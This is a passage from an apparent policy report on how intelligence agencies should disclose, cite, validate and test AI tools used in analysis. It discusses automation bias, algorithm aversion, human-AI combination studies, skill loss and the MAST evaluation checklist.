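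Hughes and colleagues also propose short, optional expert briefings immediately before meetings where a high-stakes decision depends on AI-derived intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would arrange these, drawing on the government's network of chief scientific advisers. Participants in the exercise thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room. The proposal also includes basic AI training for decision-makers and their staff, and cites evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled to understand statistics and graphs while prime minister.

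Decision-makers see annexes and optional briefings only if they ask for them, and those who know least about AI may not realise that they should. Any limitation that could change the decision therefore has to appear in the main text. For example, a minister deciding whether to have a ship boarded needs to know if the engineers never tested the tool on the smugglers' dialect. However, one of the government officials interviewed warned that describing a tool at length may lead decision-makers to give it more weight than other sources.

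### When to say that AI was used

Participants in the British study generally agreed that most finished assessments need only a statement that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues add that even this may be unnecessary when AI's role was peripheral. They asked PHIA to set a threshold for disclosure and a standard vocabulary for AI's limitations. Eleven months later, in March 2025, the government published both its current guidance on uncertainty and PHIA's analytic standards. Neither mentions AI, though PHIA may have given analysts unpublished guidance.

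The American rule is firmer. ODNI's January 2025 directive on AI, which has since had technical amendments, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies can omit the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The rule would plainly cover a report written by AI, such as the one the CIA announced in April 2026.

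Other cases are harder to judge because ODNI does not define "substantially influenced". Also, most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. A summary from a free chatbot could therefore influence an assessment as much as one from a classified system without triggering the requirement.

Hughes and colleagues distinguish peripheral uses of AI from those where an error could invalidate the assessment. An agency could apply this distinction by asking, for each use, whether an error would change a key judgement.

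| Use of AI | Could an error change the judgement? | What to tell the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Very unlikely | Nothing |
| Translating the message about valves | Yes, if the word meant "taps" | That a machine translated it, and whether a linguist checked |
| Choosing which messages the analyst reads | Yes, if it missed evidence against the judgement | What the tool searched and how much it tends to miss |
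| Drafting the key judgements | Yes | That AI drafted them, and who is responsible for them |

Analysts can apply this test only to uses of AI they know about. McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that an analyst may not know when or how somebody used AI to produce the findings she relies on. So a collecting agency that translates a message by machine would have to say so when it passes the message on.

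The American rules may soon change. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI was working on new policies and standards in March. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* reports that a White House memorandum has since ordered updated guidance on AI in intelligence settings.

### Citing a model as a source

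ODNI's December 2024 standard on citing open sources covers AI-generated reporting. Federal News Network quotes Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source specialists, as saying that the standard also applies to all-source analysis. According to Pangea Research's guide, the standard treats AI tools as sources, so analysts should give details such as the model's version, the prompt, the settings and the accuracy rate. The guide likens a tool's training data to a human source's access, and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability.

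These details help readers judge a tool's output, but calling the tool a source can obscure where a claim came from. When an LLM summarises an informant's report, the analyst should cite that report and record the LLM as part of her method. Directive 203 already allows for this, because ODNI expects analysts to identify both their sources and their methods.

When an LLM answers from what it learned in training, the analyst may have no identifiable report to cite. She can honestly cite the model, but the reader then learns only that a model produced the claim. The model may also be repeating a newspaper article that she has cited separately, which would make one source look like two. It is safer to treat the answer as a lead and cite whatever evidence she finds when she follows it up. If she finds none, the claim shouldn't support a key judgement.

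### Separating facts from judgements

A reader can't tell how uncertain a finding is if facts and interpretation are mixed, which is a particular risk with text from an LLM. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst writing at Harvard's Belfer Center, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do for its users to meet two of the American tradecraft standards: distinguishing information from assumptions and judgements, and considering alternatives.

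He imagines a surveillance team watching a suspected spy, who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way up a one-way street and stops at the roadside. A tool that reported only that the suspect drove "evasively" would present a judgement as fact. To meet the first standard, it would have to report what the team saw, with quotations and citations. It could then add separately that such driving may indicate an attempt to escape surveillance, and cite a basis for that too. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusions. To meet the second standard, it would have to offer a plausible alternative and explain why it was less persuasive.

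McMahon chose these two standards because they suit simple tests, but his June 2024 paper proposes an experiment without reporting any results. It therefore doesn't show whether the models of that time could meet the standards, and today's models are far more capable. The standards are still usable. For example, an agency could have its current model summarize 50 surveillance reports and count how many summaries present an interpretation as fact.

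He also suggests new wording for Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ODNI has adopted part of this in its directive on AI, under which staff remain responsible for analysis derived from AI. But it does not seem to have changed Directive 203. In July 2026 FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of these rules, still gave the 2015 version, though the list omits a 2022 amendment.

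Analysts will find it hard to show that their judgement is independent once they have read a model's draft. McMahon accepts that it may become hard to separate what the tool suggests from what the analyst thinks, and in 2026 The Cipher Brief still listed this as an open question for the CIA. If the analyst wrote down a provisional judgement before opening the draft, a reviewer could see what had changed, and it would be easier to mark which parts of the assessment came from the model.

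### Whether prompts and logs should travel with the assessment

Some practitioners want readers to receive much more than a label. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes extending the American standards to cover the data that goes into an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, also in The Cipher Brief, goes further, proposing a full record with each judgement. The record would show every source, the system action that found it and the analysts' decisions about it. Customers could explore this record, which would include the analysts' reasoning but not the model's account of its own reasoning, since that account may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

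The best argument for such records is that an agency can use them to measure and improve its accuracy. *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests Brier scores, which square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judgement was true, 0 if it was false), so lower scores are better. If the analyst put the chance that the valves were for a missile at 65%, her score would be 0.12 if she was right (0.35²) and 0.42 if she was wrong (0.65²). One score means little, but over hundreds of judgements an agency could see whether analysts do better with a tool, and use the records to find which sources or steps caused errors. The article acknowledges that its approach does not yet have a long track record.

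Sending the full record to every reader has drawbacks, though. Few ministers would have time to read it, and prompts can reveal what a government suspects or who its informants are. Prompts alone may also be of limited use, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently on another day. To reconstruct what happened, an agency must also keep the answers, the model's version and the documents the model used.

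PHIA's auditing rules suggest a compromise. Analysts should already keep a fully referenced version of the assessment, and they could include prompts and outputs in it for reviewers and later inquiries to examine. The minister would receive the judgement, its likelihood and confidence, and any weakness in the AI's contribution that could change the decision.

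## Relying on the tool too much, too little, and the loss of skill

An analyst is responsible for an assessment that a machine helped to write, but this protects the minister only if the analyst notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement, makes that less likely. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Over time, analysts may also lose skills they no longer practise, and with them the ability to judge the machine's work.

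Air defence offers an example of each bias. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

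### How each problem arises

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on a wrong output, for example by reporting an innocent shipment because the triage tool gave it a high score. In an error of omission, the analyst misses something because the tool didn't flag it. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player lowered his head, wore a simple disguise and left through a side exit. The system gave the camera there a lower priority and promoted higher-confidence matches from other cameras, so anyone who watched only the promoted cameras would have missed him.

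One cause of over-reliance is divided attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. An analyst with four tasks and a deadline will take time from the task that seems safest, which is often the one the machine has already done. This may explain why people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, a finding Kahn and colleagues cite from a 2016 review. A more accurate tool may therefore leave its users less likely to catch the errors it still makes.

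The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Aversion often starts with a visible mistake. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and an analyst uses it ten times a day. She will see an error about every two days, and she will remember it better than the correct answers. If she then stops using the tool and is right 80% of the time on her own, she will make four times as many errors.

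Skills may fade without practice. The National Academies list a related problem among the "ironies of automation", which is that the human contribution becomes more crucial as automation becomes more advanced. The machine handles the routine cases people used to learn on and leaves them the hard ones.

The evidence on skill is less direct than the evidence on the two biases. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites studies in which external aids improved people's immediate performance but changed how they remembered, reasoned and divided their effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which people who received fluent help from an LLM felt they understood well but learned the least. It is reasonable to fear that analysts who use LLMs for years will be unable to write a sound assessment without one, but these studies did not measure that. Debora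 Pfaff (2026), writing in the CIA's journal, warns that AI can also reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think analytically.

### Person and machine against the better of the two

If an analyst or a tool would do better alone than the two do together, the agency should consider using only the better one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

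On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). But it did worse than the better of the two, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with AI systems of equal accuracy:

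| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would have scored 73% on the hotel reviews by accepting every answer from the machine, so automation bias can't explain why they scored lower. They must have rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, an analyst's skill determines whether her checking helps, and an agency that lets its analysts' skills fade would lose the benefit of their checking.

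The type of task also mattered. Human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), and slightly better when people created something, such as a text (0.19), though this gain was not statistically significant. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the analysis is much stronger evidence about classifiers than about drafting with an LLM. Results also varied widely between experiments, so a new system could easily differ from the average.

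### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their minds. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

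People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But changing an answer is over-reliance only if the advice was wrong, so these differences in reliance don't show who relied on AI too much. There is also little data at the upper end of the range, since only 25 people answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

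In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. Across all cases, including those where the AI advice was right, the cadets changed a right answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% and the survey group did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when the advice was wrong.

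The gap between the cadets and the public may be wider than it appears. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. Advice can't mislead someone who already holds the same wrong answer. If participants were about as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, then among those who started with the right answer, roughly a tenth of the cadets and a third of the public gave it up. But people who are close to guessing have some reason to defer to an adviser, so part of what looks like bias in the public may have been sensible.

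The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and calls this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include nearly all cases of AI advice, although the paper describes them as cases in which the advice contradicted the participant. Four of the nine versions of the advice were from AI, so 236 cadets in five easier rounds should have produced about 524 cases of AI advice, and the analysis has 516. If so, cadets who kept a right answer because the AI agreed with it would count as averse to algorithms.

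The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is the best sign of good judgement among them. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but the study can't show that the teaching caused the difference, since the two groups also differed in other ways and answered three years apart.

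Cadets are closer to analysts than the public is, and the comparison suggests that error rates from lay participants may overstate those of trained people, at least on quick visual tasks. It gives no reason to think that trained people are immune, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well they combined with AI. Unlike the cadets, analysts have more than ten seconds, know their subject and have reviewers. They also work on questions that nobody can answer by sight. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, which matter most in triage.

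### Chatbots and the handover of a shift

Experiments with LLMs have found similar problems. Kim and colleagues and Irons and colleagues showed that people accept more wrong answers when a model explains them fluently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a subtler effect in a study where a chatbot's help with writing shifted both the opinions in people's text and their own opinions towards the model's suggestions. An analyst affected this way might not feel that she had deferred to the model, because she would agree with the draft by the time she finished it.

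A University of Maryland project that ran from 2020 to 2023 came closer to intelligence work. Researchers studied whether chatbots would reduce or worsen the problems that arise when one analyst takes over from another, such as missing inaccuracies or ignoring relevant information. *Developing HATIT* (Paletz, Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which the team based on interviews with intelligence professionals. Participants worked on a task set in a fictional world, with hundreds of pages of material and 59 documents, then handed it over. Some had an AI agent called Illuminate, which summarised documents in a conversational style and identified topics in social media.

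Teams with Illuminate had more accurate transactive memory, meaning members knew better who knew what, but they also felt more frustrated and more pressed for time. Knowing whom to ask is valuable at a handover, but it does not guarantee a better conclusion. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and a current LLM would summarise the documents far better. It might frustrate people less, but its fluency might also make its mistakes harder to notice.

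Later work suggests how to divide a handover between people and software. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) compared ways of combining the outgoing worker's report with the system's records. An LLM that wrote the handover directly from both produced about as much useful information as a method that first reconciled them item by item, but substantially more misinformation. The workers' reports contained strategy, intentions and warnings that the records lacked. For the analyst studying the possible invasion, this would mean letting software list which reports had arrived and which the agencies had withdrawn, while she wrote down what worried her. The researchers scored the handover reports but did not test how well people worked from them.

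### What fast platforms reward

Time pressure can affect an analyst's judgement even when no single output is wrong. In *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026), Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms change how analysts form judgements. These platforms speed up the combining and presenting of information, and they reward judgements that are quick and easy to take in. Over time, analysts find it harder to sustain deeper understanding and restraint about what they don't know. Nobody intends this effect, and it rarely shows up as an immediate error.

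He calls the process a selection effect. Suppose one analyst posts at 9 a.m. that a foreign navy is preparing a landing. At 4 p.m., another posts that the ships may be gathering for an exercise and that it's too early to tell. By then, readers have already shared the first post. If managers judge analysts by how many people read them, the first analyst will do better, and others will follow her example. The agency's output will become quicker and more confident even if neither analyst changes her mind.

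The mechanism is plausible, and an LLM that can produce a clear paragraph in seconds would strengthen it. But the argument is hard to test as it stands, because visible errors could be absent in both a healthy system and one in slow decline. An agency could test it by comparing the accuracy of quick and slow judgements on similar questions. The Cipher Brief, which favours continuous analysis over assessments with a fixed publication date, also calls for agencies to measure accuracy. If quick judgements proved as accurate as slow ones, Edmondson's concern would be much weaker.

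His remedy is for analysts to state their choice of "posture" explicitly. An analyst could, for example, mark an update as a first reading and say when she expects to have a considered view. This would take one sentence and give readers a reason to wait.

### Whether shared models make conclusions more alike

Analysts who consult the same model may reach the same conclusions. Pfaff warns that generative AI may push them towards the most common interpretation. The writing study supports part of this, since its participants moved towards the model's view. So does an experiment cited in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation*, in which people reproduced an AI system's biases in later judgements they made without it. Neither result shows how far an office of analysts would converge, because analysts also read different reports, argue with each other and answer to different reviewers.

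Convergence can be harmful even when the model is better than the analysts. Suppose three analysts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, and all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If all three instead adopt the answer of a model that is right 85% of the time, each analyst becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 85% of the time and all three are wrong together 15% of the time. A manager who treats their agreement as confirmation will be misled.

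When analysts converge on one answer to a puzzle, it may mean that more of them have found the right answer, and somebody can check. Convergence is more dangerous on a mystery because the office may lose the dissenting explanation before events show whether it was correct. An agency could look for convergence by giving the same question to analysts with and without the model and counting the distinct explanations each group produces.

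### Remedies and what they cost

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied cases involving cars, airliners and air defences, and found that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They suggest reducing it through training, design and organisational processes. The remedies proposed for analysts are of the same three kinds, and the evidence for them is uneven.

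Recording one's own judgement first has direct experimental support. According to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on a machine less often if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The protection is incomplete, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and some still abandoned right answers. It may also make an analyst cling to her first view when the tool is right. The method suits assessment better than triage because of the time it takes. An analyst can easily spare ten minutes to write down a provisional key judgement, but spending a minute on each of 160 flagged messages would take more than two and a half hours.

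Designers can deliberately slow analysts down, for instance by making them open the source passage before they can accept a claim. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. The extra effort has to be in the right place, because people in the labelling experiment corrected the AI less when correcting it took more effort. Many tools discourage correction by default, since accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form. Reversing that would be an easy improvement. But too many compulsory steps will turn into box-ticking, so it makes sense to reserve them for claims that support a key judgement.

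A second model is useful mainly for showing an analyst which of the first model's answers to check. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets ten wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about one error and disagree on 18 questions. An analyst who resolved all 18 disagreements correctly would be left with one error. But if the models learned from similar text and share six errors, they will disagree on only eight questions, and six errors will remain after she resolves them. When models agree more closely, she has less to check but may miss more mistakes. Before relying on this method, an agency needs to know how many errors its models share, which it can measure using questions with known answers.

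Analysts could regularly work through a case without AI, because skills fade without use and human-machine combinations did best where people were better than the machine. That finding compares different experiments, though, and doesn't show that practice would make a particular analyst better at checking the machine's work. Half a day a fortnight would take about 5% of an analyst's working time. If she practised on past cases with known outcomes, no current assessment would suffer, and her scores would show whether her skills were declining. Junior analysts probably need more practice than this, since they are still learning the skills that senior analysts might lose.

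In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that every analyst should receive AI literacy training. Analysts would learn to ask what questions a tool can address, whether its training data resemble the material at hand, and what its output represents, including whether it only describes the data, estimates something unmeasured or identifies a cause. They would not learn to build or operate AI tools. A companion paper, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), covers the underlying concepts, such as the difference between estimating within the range of known data and predicting from an understanding of how something works.

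Ellison distinguishes outputs that AI facilitates, which analysts could have produced themselves given time, from outputs that AI generates, which they could not. He thinks modest training may be enough for the first kind, if analysts are also required to compare a sample of the outputs with work done by hand. The second kind needs much more, because there is no human version to compare it with. The distinction is helpful but fits LLMs imperfectly. A summary of ten reports counts as facilitated, because an analyst could have written it herself, yet it may contain a statement that none of the reports supports. Checking a sample would show how often this happens, but not which sentences are wrong in the summaries left unchecked.

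He also argues that analysts can't leave this understanding to specialist colleagues, who may have an interest in making the tools seem mysterious. The warning is fair, but a general course won't reveal the faults of a particular tool. Analysts still need someone to test the tool to find those.

Ellison argues for the training without testing it. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than those with none. If the same thing happened to individuals as they learned, a one-hour introduction could make analysts more trusting without making them more discerning. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preparing 60 people to work with an AI agent on a fast surveillance task. Some read documentation, some trained alongside the agent and some had no preparation. The most valuable information included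 how the agent made decisions and where it was strong or weak, which supports spending much of the course on the tools analysts will use.

### When the tool is much better than the person

As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI did better alone than with human help. On such tasks, a person who checks the machine's work may only add errors.

In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the relevant passages caught about 81% of wrong answers and rejected about 16% of right ones. Their checking helped because about 30% of the answers were wrong. If the same people checked 100 answers from a tool that was right 95% of the time, they would catch four of the five errors but reject 15 right answers. Their judgements would be correct 84% of the time, 11 points worse than if they accepted every answer. To break even, they could wrongly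 reject only four of the 95 right answers.

People might reject fewer answers if they knew how good the tool was, though they would probably also catch fewer errors. The objection is therefore sound for tasks where the agency has measured both the tool and the checker, and where a rejection replaces the tool's answer with the checker's. The agency can change the second condition by sending rejected answers to a specialist instead. The 15 mistaken rejections would then take up the specialist's time but not reduce accuracy. The specialist would look at 19 answers out of 100, including four of the five errors.

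It may be better still to give the tool and the analyst the parts of the work each does best, so the tool finds and translates the messages and the analyst decides what they mean. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task this way in advance. On average, the combination beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

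The harm each kind of error does also matters. If one missed warning is worse than 50 false alarms, a checker who catches four missed warnings is worth having even if she raises 15 false alarms. A tool's average performance is also a poor guide to how well it handles messages from an opponent who has learned to deceive it. An experienced analyst might find those messages odd for reasons that aren't in the training data.

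On a mystery, such as whether a foreign leader will invade a neighbor, the agency usually can't show that the tool is better than the analyst. A model may translate and count better than any analyst, yet have no record of predicting what that leader will do. If the analyst and the model disagree about an invasion, their accuracy figures don't show which is right, so her reviewers need to see both arguments.

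## How to test analyst and tool together before wide use

An agency must measure how the analyst and the tool perform, both separately and together, before it can decide how to divide work between them. Validation is evidence that a system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. An agency needs to validate the model on stored data, the interface, the analyst working with the tool, and the agency's own process over time. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

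### From stored data to daily use

One medical example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then used observation and interviews with nurses to study eleven Thai clinics that had such a system. It found that social and environmental conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. One likely difference between the two settings is that the stored images were all good enough to grade, whereas clinics also have to deal with patients whose images are not.

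The National Academies cite the clinics as an example of a system that matched specialists in controlled tests and then "proved unusable". "Unusable" may be too strong. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in a live trial with 7,651 patients. But accuracy in a supervised trial does not show whether nurses can fit the system into an ordinary day, which Beede and colleagues studied.

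The triage tool for messages about missile parts could fail in similar ways.

| What the agency tests | A passing result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model on stored data | It finds 90% of the relevant old messages | Analysts read a score of 0.80 as an 80% chance |
| Interface | Analysts understand the score and can open the original message | They find the tool clear and accept its mistakes |
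| Analyst with the tool | Analysts find more relevant messages than with keyword searches | The team loses staff and nobody moves the threshold |
| Agency's process over time | After a year and two updates, analysts still find more | The smugglers change their methods, so testing has to continue |

Calculations such as those by Ish and colleagues predict how many useful items a tool should help an analyst find, but they assume she uses it as intended, which only a test with analysts can check.

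### Why analysts are hard to test

Dstl's 2023 guide draws on the laboratory's own attempts to test analysts and tools together. Its researchers could use four kinds of measure: performance (whether answers were right and how fast analysts worked), behaviour (such as the key words they spoke), physical signs such as heart rate, and analysts' own ratings of the task and the tool. Controlled experiments helped less than the researchers had hoped. Few people were free to take part and permission came slowly, so there was sometimes too little data for statistical significance.

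Even with enough people, the researchers often had no correct answer to mark against. Some questions were mysteries, and in military cases often nobody knew what the right choice had been. The guide compares this to sailing to a secret beach by following clues. Nobody is there to confirm that you landed in the right place, and if your boss later advises more sleep and better glasses, you still don't know where the beach is. In the same way, a list of an analyst's biases does not show how far her judgement was from the truth.

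Dstl recommends testing "in the wild" as well as in the laboratory. Developers give users an early version, listen to their feedback and revise it. Users help choose the measures, and everyone discusses from the start how to tell whether the tool works. Dstl also suggests the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding people find a task. Analysts fill it in before the tool arrives, after it arrives and at intervals afterwards. Managers have to promise that they are not reviewing anyone's performance, and keep that promise.

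These methods are inexpensive and can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss. They provide weaker evidence that analysts reach better judgements. Workload may fall because the tool is good or because analysts have stopped checking its output, and the questionnaire gives the same result in both cases. Dstl accepts that users may misjudge their own performance but still considers their experience relevant. This is reasonable if the agency also tests users on some cases with known answers.

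### How many cases a test needs

Suppose analysts get 70% of yes-or-no judgements right without a tool, and the agency hopes for 80% with it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference if there is none. The standard formula gives the number of judgements needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

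The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the tool raised accuracy only to 75%, the agency would need about 1,250 judgements in each group.

These judgements also have to be independent. If 29 analysts make ten each, the total is 290, but one analyst's judgements are not independent of each other, because a skilled analyst will tend to be right on most of hers. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, the agency would need about 55 analysts in each group instead of 29, or 110 in total, and few agencies could spare that many for one experiment.

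A test needs fewer cases if each analyst records a judgement, sees the tool's output and then answers again. If the tool leads analysts to correct 15% of their answers and change 5% from right to wrong, accuracy still rises by ten points, but the test needs only about 155 cases in total, compared with 580 for two separate groups. However, this design tests the tool as a second opinion and doesn't show what happens when the analyst reads the tool's draft first.

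Rare failures take many trials to detect. If a tool completes 300 trials without a failure, the agency can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a tool that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). At 10,000 messages a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 failures daily. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would hold only for material like that in the trials.

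### The MAST checklist

An agency can inspect a tool's design before it has enough cases to measure results. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for doing this. A group in a 2019 programme supported by ODNI and the US Department of Homeland Security based it on the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203.

Researchers led from Arizona State University tested the checklist by building two versions of the same tool, one designed to score high and the other low. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, READIT, which groups news reports by topic and summarises them. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) reports how 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security rated it, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

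| Criterion | What raters judge | High version | Low version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the system identifies its sources and methods | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Uncertainty | Whether it indicates how uncertain a result is, and why | 2.91 | 2.42 |
| Distinguishing | Whether users can tell its results from the underlying data | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| Alternatives | Whether it identifies and assesses other plausible results | 2.91 | 1.25 |
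| Relevance | Whether it gives users useful information and insight | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| Logic | Whether users can understand how it reached a result | 3.18 | 2.25 |
| Change | Whether it explains how results differ from earlier ones | 2.82 | 1.75 |
| Accuracy | Whether its results are precise and clear | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Visualisation | Whether its charts help users understand the data | 3.09 | 2.42 |

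The high version let analysts open the original articles and read about the models and training data. The low version showed only summaries. Both versions grouped documents the same way, which may be why their relevance scores were almost equal.

The largest gap was on alternatives, but it came from a modest feature that let users of the high version reorder a chart to group closely related topics. Under Directive 203, analysts should do far more, such as consider whether ships are gathering for an invasion or an exercise. So a tool can score well on alternatives without offering any rival explanations.

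LLMs create a similar problem with sourcing. A rater who sees a link after every sentence may give full marks, even though tests have found that the cited pages often fail to support the claims. An agency could require raters to check a sample of citations before they score. With that change, MAST would be a useful list of questions for a developer, in terms that American analysts already know.

### Building a tool around the checklist

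PADTHAI-MM is a design method that uses MAST from the first plans to the working tool. Cohen and colleagues number its steps from 0 to 9 and illustrate them with READIT:

- **Step 0: find an opportunity.** The team asks users and other stakeholders where a tool could help. It chose the monitoring of social media for security threats.
- **Step 1: set goals for what the tool does.** These include acceptable error rates and legal limits. READIT was to collect relevant posts, rank them by influence and summarise them.
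- **Step 2: set target MAST ratings.** The team aimed for "excellent" in the high version and "fair" in the low one.
- **Step 3: propose features.** The team estimates which criteria each feature would serve.
- **Step 4: combine the features into mock-ups.** These show how a person would use the whole system.
- **Step 5: have outsiders rate the mock-ups.** Forty-three people recruited online watched a demonstration of one version or the other. The high version scored better on eight of the nine criteria.
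- **Step 6: keep, redesign or discard.** The team redesigned READIT because it had no suitable social media data. It switched to fictional news reports about a terrorist plot.
- **Step 7: build working prototypes.**
- **Step 8: test the prototypes with likely users on realistic tasks.** The 23 analysts did this.
- **Step 9: compare the results with the goals.** The team then releases the tool, improves it or returns to an earlier step. The researchers judged that READIT had met its goals and stopped there, since they had built it for research.

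The later steps matter because a good rating for a mock-up is weak evidence about a working system. Before its redesign, READIT met its MAST targets as a mock-up, but pilot participants and stakeholders doubted that it could become a credible tool for real analysts.

Cohen and colleagues' method requires MAST ratings of the mock-ups but only encourages teams to measure whether a prototype improves decisions. An agency using it should make that measurement compulsory and decide in step 1 how large an improvement would justify the tool.

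### Higher ratings without better results

In the experiment with READIT, the analysts looked for the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city. They had about an hour to search the reports, some of which were red herrings, and write a 250-word answer. Four researchers scored each answer against the known solution. Analysts with the high version gave it a better total rating (27.8 out of 36, against 19.9 for the low version) and considered it less risky. But their answers scored 2.82 on average, against 3.33 for those with the low version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also took about ten minutes longer, according to Cohen and colleagues.

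With only 11 and 12 analysts in the two groups, the experiment was too small to show which version led to better reports. A rough 95% range for the effect of the high version runs from about two points worse to one point better. The researchers couldn't recruit as many analysts as they wanted. They also suspect that some participants misread a chart, thinking that larger circles meant more important topics when they meant more ordinary ones. The checklist had not revealed this problem, and the high version scored well for visualisation.

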